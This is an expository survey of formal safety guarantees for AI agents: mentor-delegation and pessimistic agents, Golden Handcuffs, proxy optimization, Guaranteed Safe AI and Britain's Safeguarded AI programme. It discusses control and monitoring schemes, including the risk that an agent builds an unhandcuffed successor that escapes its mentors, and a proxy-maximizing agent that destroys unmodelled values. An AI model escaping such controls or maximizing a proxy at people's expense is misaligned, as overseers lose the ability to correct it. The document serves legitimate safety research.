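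Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter show that this is true of every policy. For any two policies that eventually act differently, some computable environment gives a reward of 1 forever after the first policy's action at the point where they diverge, and 0 forever after the second's. The second policy does worse in that environment, so it can't dominate the first. Even doing nothing forever is Pareto optimal, so Pareto optimality is no reason to prefer a policy.

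Nobody would choose a dogmatic prior on purpose, and Leike and Hutter call the programming languages behind such priors unnatural. But researchers have not agreed on what makes a programming language natural. Requiring a short translation into a reference language leaves open which reference language to choose. A dogmatic language can also meet that requirement, because with a threshold of 0.001 instead of 0.1, a program in it needs only ten extra bits to run an ordinary program.

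A bad prior does less damage if there are no traps. Leike and Hutter note that a Bayesian agent that looks ever further ahead approaches optimal behavior in a class of environments where it can always get from any state to any other. In general environments, researchers can make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a world at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if that world were real. This can free the agent from a dogma, but can also lead it into a trap.

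### An agent that tries everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows how serious that danger is. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best it could achieve from its current position. This requirement is weak because an agent caught in a trap meets it once it does as well as any agent could there.

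The assumption is that the true environment offers no way to earn close to the maximum reward forever. Suppose an asymptotically optimal agent keeps passing a red button but only ever presses it seven times.

1. Imagine an environment identical to the true one, except that the eighth press brings maximum reward forever. A computer could simulate it if it could simulate the true one.
2. Up to the eighth press, the agent would see the same things in both environments, so it would press the button only seven times in the imagined one too.
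3. It would then pass up the maximum reward forever, so it would not be asymptotically optimal there.

The same reasoning applies to any other finite number of presses, so the agent must press the button infinitely often. In every recognizable situation that keeps recurring, it must also keep repeating every other computable course of action, for any fixed number of steps. If one of these courses of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 attempts, and that chance approaches zero as the attempts continue.

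With probability 1, then, the agent either is destroyed or loses every recurring opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent that cannot destroy itself has normally lost many other abilities too, though they accept that there could be odd exceptions.

One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have to jump to find out.

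The agent is destroyed because it must eventually do as well as possible in *every* computable environment, including those that reward the eighth press. The result doesn't apply to curious agents without this requirement. AIXI doesn't meet it and may stop exploring, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable.

They illustrate this with what amounts to a choice between two more levers. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown round and 1 in every round from then on, but there is a 50% chance that this round never comes. The agent values a reward at 90% of the same reward one round earlier. At the start, there is a 25% chance that the uncertain lever already gives 1, so trying it once is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it. If the agent tries it in round 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls below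 1%. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent gives up, and if the lever starts giving rewards in round 101, the agent never finds out.

### Delegating to an advisor

An agent can learn which acts are dangerous from a person who already knows, instead of by trying them. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can either act itself or let an advisor act and watch what the advisor does. In the lever game, the agent delegates once, sees which lever the advisor pulls, and pulls that one from then on.

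This doesn't contradict the proof about the levers, because the advisor brings in knowledge that the agent lacks.

Kosoy makes two assumptions about the advisor. In every state, the advisor never takes an act that leads into a trap, and has at least some small probability of taking an act that is best in the long run. Otherwise the advisor may be quite bad at the task. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, and proceeds as follows:

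1. It picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of rounds.
2. Before each act, it checks whether the advisor might take that act according to every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the act is safe, because the advisor never enters traps.
3. If any remaining hypothesis rules the act out, the agent delegates.
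4. It updates its probabilities after each round and drops any hypothesis that becomes too improbable.

If the agent cares about roughly the next n rounds, its regret grows at most like n^(3/4), and the number of delegations grows like n^(1/4). Ignoring constants, a horizon of 10,000 rounds gives a regret of 1,000 and 10 delegations, while a horizon of 100 million rounds gives a regret of a million and 100 delegations. The share of reward lost falls from 10% to 1%.

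The constants in the regret bound are large, however. With 100 hypotheses, the bound exceeds the total available reward unless the horizon is longer than a trillion rounds, even if the one constant Kosoy leaves unspecified is 1. The agent may do much better in practice, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee for environments that no finite list can cover. It hands control to a mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of handing over control falls to zero. They tested it on a 10-by-10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that took away 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than the mentor and three asymptotically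 optimal agents, and it handed over control in about 7% of steps. Cohen and colleagues don't claim that Mentee is safe overall. Its exploration is as safe as its mentor, but it could walk into a trap while pursuing a reward it wrongly expects.

### Pessimism and precedent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent designed to avoid mistakes of that kind too. The agent ranks its world models, which are mathematical descriptions of how its actions might change the world, from most to least probable. Starting with the most probable, it selects models until their probabilities add up to at least a fixed threshold β, such as 95%. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward among those models. This is similar to Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, except that the set of models changes as the agent learns.

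Such an agent would explore very little by itself, so it can hand control to a mentor. It samples one world model and one guess about how the mentor behaves, and uses them to estimate the value the mentor would achieve. It hands over control if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. As with Mentee, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of handing over control falls to zero.

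The main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened and that a computer could recognize within certain limits of time and memory.

1. Among the agent's models is one that matches the true environment until E happens and pays zero forever afterwards.
2. While E hasn't happened, this model predicts everything as well as the true one does, so evidence can't lower its probability relative to the truth.
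3. If β is high enough, this model very probably stays in the set that the agent considers.
4. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or hands over to the mentor.

The agent will therefore probably never cause the first occurrence of E. Designers don't have to describe E, or even think of it. This is an advantage in cases like the conservationist's, where nobody had listed the danger.

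The imagined world in step 1 is almost the same as the one behind the dogmatic prior. In both, the agent fears that unfamiliar acts will lead to something terrible, and nothing it sees while sticking to familiar acts can remove that fear. The pessimistic agent avoids paralysis because its mentor shows it which acts are worth taking.

The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. The probability that it breaks precedent for a given E is at most (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is the true environment's prior probability and c is the disaster version's prior probability divided by w. If c and w are both 1/1,000, keeping this bound to 1% requires a β of 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a long time first, so that the true environment starts with a much higher probability.

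A pessimistic agent can still do better than its mentor. In one example, choosing heads gives a reward of 1, choosing tails gives 0.5, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

### Golden Handcuffs

In April 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, described a simpler agent with more precise guarantees. It is a version of AIXI that believes it has a great deal to lose. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows for a reward of −L, where L is a large number. The agent never actually receives a negative reward. At each step, it does the following:

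1. If it is already in the middle of a spell under a mentor's control, the mentor chooses the act.
2. Otherwise, it calculates the highest expected reward it could get from here on, averaged over future steps with later ones counting for less. If this is −1 or lower, a mentor takes over for one step.
3. With a small probability that falls over time, it instead starts a longer spell under a mentor picked at random.
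4. In all other cases, it takes the act with the highest expected reward.

Suppose L is 999 and the agent has a familiar plan that reliably yields a reward of 0.8. A new plan would yield 1 if it worked, but might lead to a reward of −999 forever. The agent prefers the new plan only if it thinks the chance of disaster is below 0.02%. If every available act carries at least a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster, the agent's expected reward can't be above −1, so a mentor takes over.

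The safety result depends on the breadth of AIXI's prior. For any simple event, the prior includes worlds in which that event triggers a reward of −L forever. The shorter the program that recognizes the event, the more weight these worlds get. So if L is large enough, the agent expects less than −1 from making the event happen for the first time. It will either choose something else or, if nothing else is better, hand control to a mentor.

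Ebtekar and Cohen prove that when L is at least 2^(K + C), the agent's own reward-maximizing policy never causes the event before a mentor does. Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes the event, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the event. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's bound, this one doesn't depend on how probable the agent initially considered the true environment.

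Once a mentor has caused an event, the protection weakens gradually. If L is 1,000 times larger than the minimum, the event must have happened 36 times before the agent's own policy can cause it.

The performance result compares the agent with its best mentor, leaving out mentors the agent hardly ever picks. For any small ε, the agent's prospects may be worse than that mentor's by ε or more at some steps, but the number of these steps among the first T grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε). Ignoring constants and the extra ε in the exponent, this limit is about 10,000 of the first million steps (1%) and a million of the first billion (0.1%).

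This regret compares the agent with the best mentor starting from the agent's current position. If the agent had already fallen into a trap, the best mentor could do no better from there, so the regret would be zero. Protection against traps therefore has to come from the safety result and the mentors.

The agent also relies on its mentors for a long time. The table uses the schedule from the proof and assumes the agent values each step's reward at 99% of the previous step's. The last column counts only the randomly started spells.

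| Step | Chance of starting a mentor spell | Length of spell | Share of steps under a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 115 steps | 93% |
| 1 million | 1% | 230 steps | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 steps | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 461 steps | 4% |

Safety handovers add to this, but their total is limited. If L is 999 and the true environment has a prior probability of 1/1,000, the expected number over the agent's entire existence is at most about 690,000.

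### Testing the assumptions

All of these agents need a mentor who stays out of traps. In an earlier post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, Kosoy conceded that this kind of requirement is unrealistic for humans. It also makes the theory unsuitable for studying how AI might help prevent catastrophes, since the advisor must already be able to avoid them all.

However, a mentor doesn't have to recognize danger. Cohen and Hutter point out that some catastrophes may require a series of acts so complicated that a human would never stumble into it, though the same human might not spot the danger if an agent began it. For these catastrophes, a mentor who demonstrates what to do is safer than a supervisor who tries to veto bad acts.

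A mentor who is safe when acting alone may not be safe when taking over from an agent. A pilot who would never put an airplane into a dive may still crash if handed the controls during one. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that each mentor inherits the results of others' actions, and that researchers need to study whether mentors can stay safe under those conditions. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

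The proofs also assume that the true environment is among those the agent considers possible. Suppose the agent facing the two levers considers only worlds where the left lever is the good one. Every hypothesis then implies that the advisor would pull left, so Kosoy's agent pulls left without asking. If the right lever is actually the good one, the agent breaks the machine. A broader prior makes this error less likely, but it spreads the probability more thinly across hypotheses, which weakens several of the bounds.

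The Golden Handcuffs agent uses AIXI's prior, which is broad enough to make this assumption fairly mild, but no computer can calculate with that prior. Cohen and Hutter's method uses a more limited set of models, so the calculations are possible in principle but far too slow for a powerful agent. A practical version would have to leave out most models. If it left out the one in which a particular new event leads to disaster, the argument that the agent will avoid that event would fail. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate the ideal, but they report no experiments.

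### What caution costs

The Golden Handcuffs agent treats good and bad surprises alike. If L is large enough to stop it from being the first to cause any event that a program of a certain length can recognize, it also can't be the first to prove an open theorem whose proof a program of that length can check. Ebtekar and Cohen accept that a mentor must achieve such results before their agent will. More adventurous mentors would give the agent more freedom, but someone would have to establish that those mentors were safe.

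Covering more complicated events also makes the performance guarantee take effect much later. Each extra bit in the event's description doubles the required L. The main terms of the regret bound grow with the square of L, so doubling L multiplies the number of steps before the bound becomes informative by about 64. With one mentor, an L of 999 and a prior probability of 1/1,000 for the true environment, the bound becomes informative after about 4 × 10²² steps. The agent might learn far sooner, since this is only an upper bound on its losses.

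Even when the agent matches its mentor, the result may be mediocre. Suppose the machine with two levers also has a middle lever that always gives a reward of 0.6, and the mentor always pulls that one. An agent that copies the mentor never breaks the machine and has no regret relative to the mentor, but it gets 0.4 less per round than someone who knows which outer lever is good.

If the agent tossed a coin to choose between the outer levers and then stuck with its choice, its average reward would be 0.5 a round, so copying the mentor is better. If the middle lever gave a reward of 0.4, tossing the coin would have the higher expected reward, but it would also break half the machines. A designer who thinks a broken machine is worse than one that gives no reward could still prefer the middle lever.

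## Whether a guarantee proved in a model holds in the world

Every guarantee described so far is a theorem about a mathematical model, such as a table of states, a machine with two levers or a list of hypotheses. A valid proof shows that the conclusion is true if the premises are, but someone still has to judge whether the premises are true of the actual boat, patient or piece of software.

A guarantee can fail in practice because the model leaves out how the world actually works, the stated goal leaves out something that matters, or the proof contains a mistake. Cryptographers learned this early because people regularly try to break their systems.

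### "Provably secure" codes

In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could efficiently break his encryption system could also factor a large number into primes. Mathematicians believed factoring was very hard, so people called the system "provably secure". *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, a 2013 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives several reasons why that phrase is misleading.

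One is that nobody had proved that factoring is hard. Rabin's theorem only links the security of the system to that belief.

Another is that real attackers can do things that the formal requirements don't cover. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker might trick a user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing. A toy version with n = 77 shows why this is so damaging:

1. To encrypt a number, a sender squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by 77. Only the user knows that 77 = 7 × 11.
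2. The attacker picks 10. Its square is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23, so the attacker asks the user to decrypt 23.
3. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave 23, namely 10, 32, 45 and 67. The user can't tell which one the attacker started with. Suppose the user replies with 45.
4. The attacker subtracts 10 from 45 to get 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77. The attacker can now decrypt everything.

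The trick works for two of the four possible replies, and the attacker can try again if it fails. Rabin's theorem remains true. Its proof gives a way to factor n using any decryption device, and Rivest's attacker uses the user as that device. Other attackers have exploited a system's error messages or measured how much electricity a computer uses while decrypting.

Proofs can also be wrong. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a "provably secure" digital signature scheme. Its four-page proof contained an error that nobody had noticed, and in 2009 Hwang and colleagues showed that the scheme was easy to break.

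MIRI still recommends proofs because they provide more precision than any other method and give designers more confidence than they would otherwise have. A note to the post distinguishes proofs about an AI system's internal structure from proofs about its behavior in the physical world. For example, the designer of the assistant that buys fruit for H might prove that its program always picks the fruit with the highest calculated value. This is true whatever H likes, provided the computer runs the program correctly. To prove that H will get the right fruit, the designer would also need premises about H and the shop. Proofs about internal structure can therefore help to establish that an agent is a sound chooser, but only proofs about its behavior in the physical world can help to establish that it wins.

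The same note quotes a 2005 comment by Yudkowsky about why proofs are useful. If the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. But a plan in the world can fail at any step. If each of ten thousand steps has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, the whole plan works only 37% of the time.

### No free lunch

The no free lunch theorems show a drawback of trying to avoid false premises by assuming nothing about the world. They concern algorithms that search a finite set of points, trying one new point at a time, and are scored only on the values they find. Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all such algorithms have the same average performance over a finite set of functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation and every function in it is equally likely. "Closed under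 permutation" means that if the set contains a function, it also contains every function made by shuffling that function's values among the points.

For example, suppose each of three boxes either holds a prize or is empty, and all eight arrangements are equally likely. An agent that opens two boxes finds at least one prize in six of the eight arrangements, whichever two it opens, even if it chooses the second after seeing what is in the first.

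Now suppose the agent knows that the box to the right of a prize always holds a prize too. Only four arrangements remain, with zero, one, two or three prizes at the right-hand end. An agent that starts on the right finds a prize in its first box in three of the four arrangements, but one that starts on the left does so in only one. This set isn't closed under permutation, so some agents do better than others.

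The theorem applies when every arrangement is equally likely, or in similar cases where the agent can't infer anything about what it hasn't seen from what it has. It therefore doesn't prove that no learning method is better than any other, though people sometimes cite it as proof of that. Igel and Toussaint report that the sets of arrangements it applies to, those closed under permutation, are rare and that practical problems are unlikely to form one. With three boxes, 15 of the 255 possible sets are closed under permutation (6%), and with four boxes, only 31 of 65,535 are (0.05%). *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that for functions of a real number, the result disappears except in a few extreme cases.

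Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, also explains that the theorems are consistent with performance bounds that assume nothing about which problems an algorithm will face. The regret bound for following experts is one such bound. It guarantees that the agent will do nearly as well as its best expert, but if every sequence of doors is equally likely, each expert will be right only half the time on average.

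A designer who wants to guarantee good results, not just results close to some benchmark, therefore has to assume something about the world. Wolpert points out that even cross-validation, the routine practice of testing a learning method on data held back from training, needs such an assumption to justify it.

### When the truth is missing from the list

The proofs about agents with mentors rely on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is one of those the agent considers possible. If it isn't, the agent's prior is misspecified, and more evidence may make the agent more confident in a falsehood.

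Suppose it rains on 30% of days, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that it rains on 10% of days or on 80%, and starts out thinking them equally likely. After 100 days, 30 of them wet, the ratio of their probabilities is (0.1/0.8)³⁰ × (0.9/0.2)⁷⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁸ to 1 in favor of 10%. The agent is practically certain of something false, because 10% fits the data better than 80% does. It will pay 89 cents each day for a ticket that pays $1 if the day is dry, and it will lose 19 cents a day on average.

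How much this matters depends on the choice. If the ticket cost 60 cents, the agent would be right to buy it, although it would expect to gain 30 cents and would gain only 10 on average.

The agent could also notice that something is wrong, because if it rained on only 10% of days, the chance of 30 or more wet days in 100 would be about one in 40 million. But an agent that only compares the hypotheses on its list will never calculate this figure, so a designer has to add a separate test of whether any hypothesis fits.

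Such a test works only for errors that show up in the data before they cause damage, such as a broken machine.

### The optimizer's curse

Estimates that are correct on average can also mislead an agent. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, imagine three options that are all worth exactly zero. The agent's estimate of each option has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the agent picks the option with the highest estimate, it will overestimate that option's value by 0.85 on average.

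Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the agent tends to choose an option whose estimate is too high. The problem gets worse as the agent considers more options, with the highest estimate averaging about 1.54 for ten worthless options and about 2.51 for a hundred. An agent that searches through millions of plans will therefore tend to find plans its model overestimates.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior about how good such options usually are. Suppose the true values of similar options vary around zero with standard deviation τ, and the errors in the estimates have standard deviation σ. The agent should multiply each estimate by τ²/(τ² + σ²). If the true values vary as much as the errors, this halves every estimate. If every option's true value is zero, τ is 0 and so is every corrected estimate.

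This correction can change the agent's choice as well as its expectations. Suppose τ is 3. A well-studied option has an estimated value of 5 with an error of 1, and a speculative one has an estimated value of 8 with an error of 4. The corrected values are 4.5 and 2.9, so the agent should choose the well-studied option.

If the prior and the assumed error distribution are correct, the correction removes all of the expected disappointment. Each corrected value is then the option's expected value given everything the agent has observed, so picking the highest one introduces no bias.

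A wrong prior only partly solves the problem. Suppose the agent believes that τ and σ are both 1, but τ is really 0.5. With three options, the uncorrected estimate of the chosen one averages about 0.95, while its true value averages 0.19. The agent halves the estimate to 0.47, which is closer but still too high. An agent can learn τ from how widely the estimates for many similar options vary. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes a hierarchical Bayesian analysis that does this. The agent can't learn τ this way for an option unlike any it has seen.

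(Smith and Winkler's paper also needed a correction. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, reported an error in the simulation behind one of their sets of results. Their general conclusions survived, and the figure of 0.85 was not among the results they corrected.)

### A goal with something missing

Better estimates don't help with a value that the agent's goal leaves out. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth studies a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) in which an agent maximizes a proxy goal that covers only some of the features that matter.

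In Neth's example, people care equally about happiness, x, and beauty, y, so the true utility is x + y. Neither feature can fall below 0, and limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ to be at most 20. Utility is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. Suppose the world starts with both at 3, for a total of 6, and an agent sets out to maximize happiness alone.

The agent may first use up spare resources, which raises happiness to 3.58 without reducing beauty and brings the total to 6.58. After that, it can increase happiness only by reducing beauty. It ends with happiness at 4.25 and beauty at 0. The world is then worse than it was before the agent started, even though a proof that the agent maximizes its goal would be correct.

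Omitting a feature from the proxy isn't always so harmful. If both features had started at 2, the agent would have raised the total slightly, from 4 to 4.25. Neth proposes a condition, called Actual Balance, under which an agent that keeps maximizing the proxy must eventually do harm. The condition holds when some omitted feature starts above its minimum and every possible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting world.

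Neth also considers the suggestion that an agent is safe if its preferences obey the axioms of decision theory. An agent that cares only about happiness can obey all of them, and Neth points out that an AI system that kills everyone could too.

### Consequences nobody has modeled

If a goal covers all of an act's consequences, the model has to cover them too. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that we have almost no idea what those consequences are. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who, on a whim, spares a pregnant woman whose distant descendant is Adolf Hitler. Many ordinary acts also affect who will be born, if only by slightly changing when people meet. The consequences we can foresee may be a tiny part of the total.

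A common reply is that the unforeseeable consequences cancel out. The woman's descendants might include a tyrant or someone who stops one, and the bandit has no reason to think either more likely. In a 2016 paper, the philosopher Hilary Greaves accepted this reply for cases of what she called "simple" cluelessness, like the bandit's, where the agent's evidence supports both possibilities equally.

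The reply defends the use of expected utility, but it doesn't show that an agent can guarantee good outcomes. Suppose an act has a foreseeable benefit of 1 and unforeseeable effects that average zero with a standard deviation of 1,000. Its expected value is positive, so the agent should perform it, but the chance that it makes things better overall is only about 50.04%.

Greaves thought other cases were harder. A charity that prevents malaria deaths may change the size of a country's population, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good in the long run and that it would be bad. The evidence isn't the same on both sides, and nobody knows how to weigh it. Greaves called this "complex" cluelessness and suggested representing it with a set of probabilities. If the foreseeable benefit is 1 and the long-run effects have an expected value between −50 and 50, the total is between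 −49 and 51. Like the sailor who couldn't say how likely her boat was to be seaworthy, a donor to the charity can't choose by expected utility alone.

These donors can at least describe what they are unsure about. In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule under which an agent that thinks of a new possibility keeps its old probabilities in the same proportions. Suppose the conservationist thought it 60% likely that the moth would eat the cactus and 40% likely that it wouldn't. She then realizes that the moth might attack native plants and gives this a probability of 10%. Under the rule, the other two probabilities fall to 54% and 36%.

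Steele and Stefánsson reject this as a general rule, because learning of a new possibility can provide evidence about the old ones. If the conservationist thought of native plants because someone told her that such moths eat almost anything, she should also think it more likely that the moth will eat the cactus. No rule for revising probabilities helps until she has thought of the new possibility.

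In a 2025 series of essays, DiGiovanni applied this problem to people who want to do the most good for everyone, over all of time. DiGiovanni argued that we are unaware of so many important consequences that the expected values of our acts are too imprecise to favor one act over another. This worry is reasonable for such an ambitious goal, but it matters much less for the fruit assistant, because a designer can promise that H will have the right fruit by tonight without promising anything about the next century. Limiting a guarantee in this way makes it easier to trust, but consequences outside the limit can still happen.

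### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is the most prominent proposal for applying mathematical guarantees to advanced AI. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They propose requiring developers of dangerous systems to demonstrate safety in advance, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better theory eventually reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% a decade.

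Tests alone give limited assurance. A self-driving car that fails on average once every million miles has a 37% chance of completing a million-mile test without failing. Passing the test rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about three failures per million miles. This bound also assumes that conditions stay the same, but Dalrymple and colleagues mention that other drivers may become more aggressive once they get used to such cars.

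Their approach has three components, each of which can be more or less rigorous.

| Component | What it does | Weakest version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the system's outputs affect the world | No model | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | No specification | A complete description of everything people might want |
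| Verifier | Shows how reliably the system meets the specification, given the world model | No quantitative guarantee | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

For most goals, a designer can't use the strongest kind of world model. If a prize is behind one of two doors, for example, no agent can be certain of finding it in every possible world. A specification such as "never open a door without asking" could hold in every world, but it concerns what the system does and not what happens as a result. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise write that verifying outcomes requires a world model.

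The world model doesn't have to be exact. To guarantee that a machine won't overheat, a designer only needs a reliable upper limit on its temperature. For people, whose behavior is very hard to predict, the model can cover a range of possible actions, and the verifier can check that the system is safe for all of them. This is a worst-case rule, so the guarantee depends on whether the range includes what people actually do.

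The model can also include a chance that it is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a thousand steps, this guarantee is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only about 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The difference comes entirely from the model's accuracy, since the proof is equally sound in both cases.

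Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, warns that a model that predicts well may still not be good enough. A driving model might learn that poor visibility goes with a higher risk of collisions, but a safety engineer needs to know how the risk would change if visibility got worse or a sensor began to fail. That depends on causes, and patterns in past data can be misleading about them. For example, if cautious drivers stay home in fog, collisions per day might fall even though fog makes each journey more dangerous.

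Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that an AI system could pose a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that good enough models were possible. But the AI system would need to model only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan that might. Its model may also be one that no human can inspect. The second reply, which is stronger, is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so that other people can find the mistakes.

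### What critics say is missing

Critics of the proposal doubt that anyone can build adequate world models for the dangers that matter most. They point to existing uses of formal verification, such as the checks engineers ran for internal flaws in the Perseverance rover's software before it landed on Mars in 2021. Those proofs didn't cover the physical landing, or even a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. If so, perfect software would reduce a 50% failure rate only to about 40%.

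Biology is much harder to model than a rover's software. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a machine for making DNA could come with a proof that it can't produce certain pathogens. The critics reply that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A simulation also needs data on its starting conditions, and researchers took years to map about a millionth of one human brain.

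Even if the model were perfect, a buyer would still have to know that their machine is the one the proof describes, with no hidden changes or manufacturing faults. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet has no direct way to check which system is answering.

Defenders of the approach reply that a guarantee doesn't need a precise simulation. To show that a virus can't infect people, it may be enough to show that none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell. Defenders accept that this cautious test would also reject some useful gene therapies. The example shows how a coarse model can support a strong conclusion, but the conclusion is only about infection, and a DNA sequence could also be dangerous because it codes for a toxin.

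Defenders also recommend monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simpler backup controller if observations stop matching the world model. The proof assumes that the model is right, and the monitor tests that assumption. The same kind of test would have alerted the agent who was certain that it rained on 10% of days. One skeptic objects that nobody with a real guarantee would need a monitor, but this applies only to an unconditional guarantee. Monitoring helps only if the warning comes while the backup can still recover, so the designer also has to prove that the system never gets too close to a trap.

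As for matching the proof to the machine, defenders suggest cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware.

The two sides partly agree. Defenders say the method suits areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and that it probably won't produce safe chatbots. Critics accept that formal verification is useful for checking software. Neither side expects a proof of safety soon for general-purpose systems that talk to the public, though much of the demand for guarantees comes from people worried about those systems.

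### The British program

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a program called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple started. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work behind a "gatekeeper" that checked its outputs against mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only this way.

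ARIA has since cancelled the part of the program meant to pay a team to develop the necessary machine-learning abilities, and moved its £18 million into tools for modeling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI was improving faster than expected, so there was much less point in funding that work. Nora Ammann later replaced Dalrymple as director. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had also disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for uses in the physical world and turned to cybersecurity.

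In May 2026 Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, added that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The program is due to end in late 2027. In early December 2026, ARIA's funding page for *Safeguarded AI* was inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, under clearly stated assumptions about what attackers can do. A separate team will then try to break each system. This test is sensible given Rivest's attack, because a skilled opponent may find an ability that the assumptions leave out.

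The change of plan partly supports the critics, because they already thought proofs worked for software. They also expected AI to help with proofs before it helped much with modeling, but doubted that the help would come in time to matter. ARIA now expects AI agents to make large-scale verification practical, which counts against that doubt. It is still unclear how far beyond software such verification will extend.

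### What cheap proofs change

AI systems can now write long proofs that a small, trusted program can check line by line. Dalrymple and colleagues note that such a checker may need only a few hundred lines of code, so people don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof. Checking proofs this way nearly eliminates errors like the one in the 2007 signature scheme, but the proof's assumptions or the stated goal can still be wrong. Ammann writes that as verification grows, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions."

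Suppose a guarantee has a 10% chance of resting on a bad world model, a 5% chance of using a bad specification and a 5% chance of containing a faulty proof, and that these errors are independent. The chance of at least one error is 18.8%. Perfect proof-checking would reduce it to 14.5%.

Making proofs faster to produce can also indirectly reduce the other two risks. A designer may settle for one model and one specification if a proof takes months of expert work, but if it takes an hour, the designer can test the system against a hundred different models and see which assumptions the result depends on. AI systems can also search for cases where a specification allows something its author would reject. Both methods make it easier to find mistakes that people could recognize, though neither is certain to reveal a danger nobody has thought of.

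An AI system that can generate and check thousands of designs may also find some that pass only because the world model is wrong, much as an agent comparing many options tends to pick one it overrates. Suppose that only one design in 1,000 is safe, that safe designs always pass, and that the model misses the flaw in 1% of unsafe ones. About ten unsafe designs will then pass for each safe one, so a design that passes has only about a 9% chance of being safe. If a better model missed the flaw in only 0.01% of unsafe designs, that chance would rise to about 91%. Rechecking the proofs would not change either figure, because they are all valid.

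## Whether well-meant errors stay small

Researchers who want designers to secure an agent's aims first are relying on the prediction that an agent trying to help will make mostly small mistakes that people can correct. If that is right, designers can leave much of the agent's knowledge and skill for later, but they can't do so if its sincere mistakes can be as disastrous as hostile acts.

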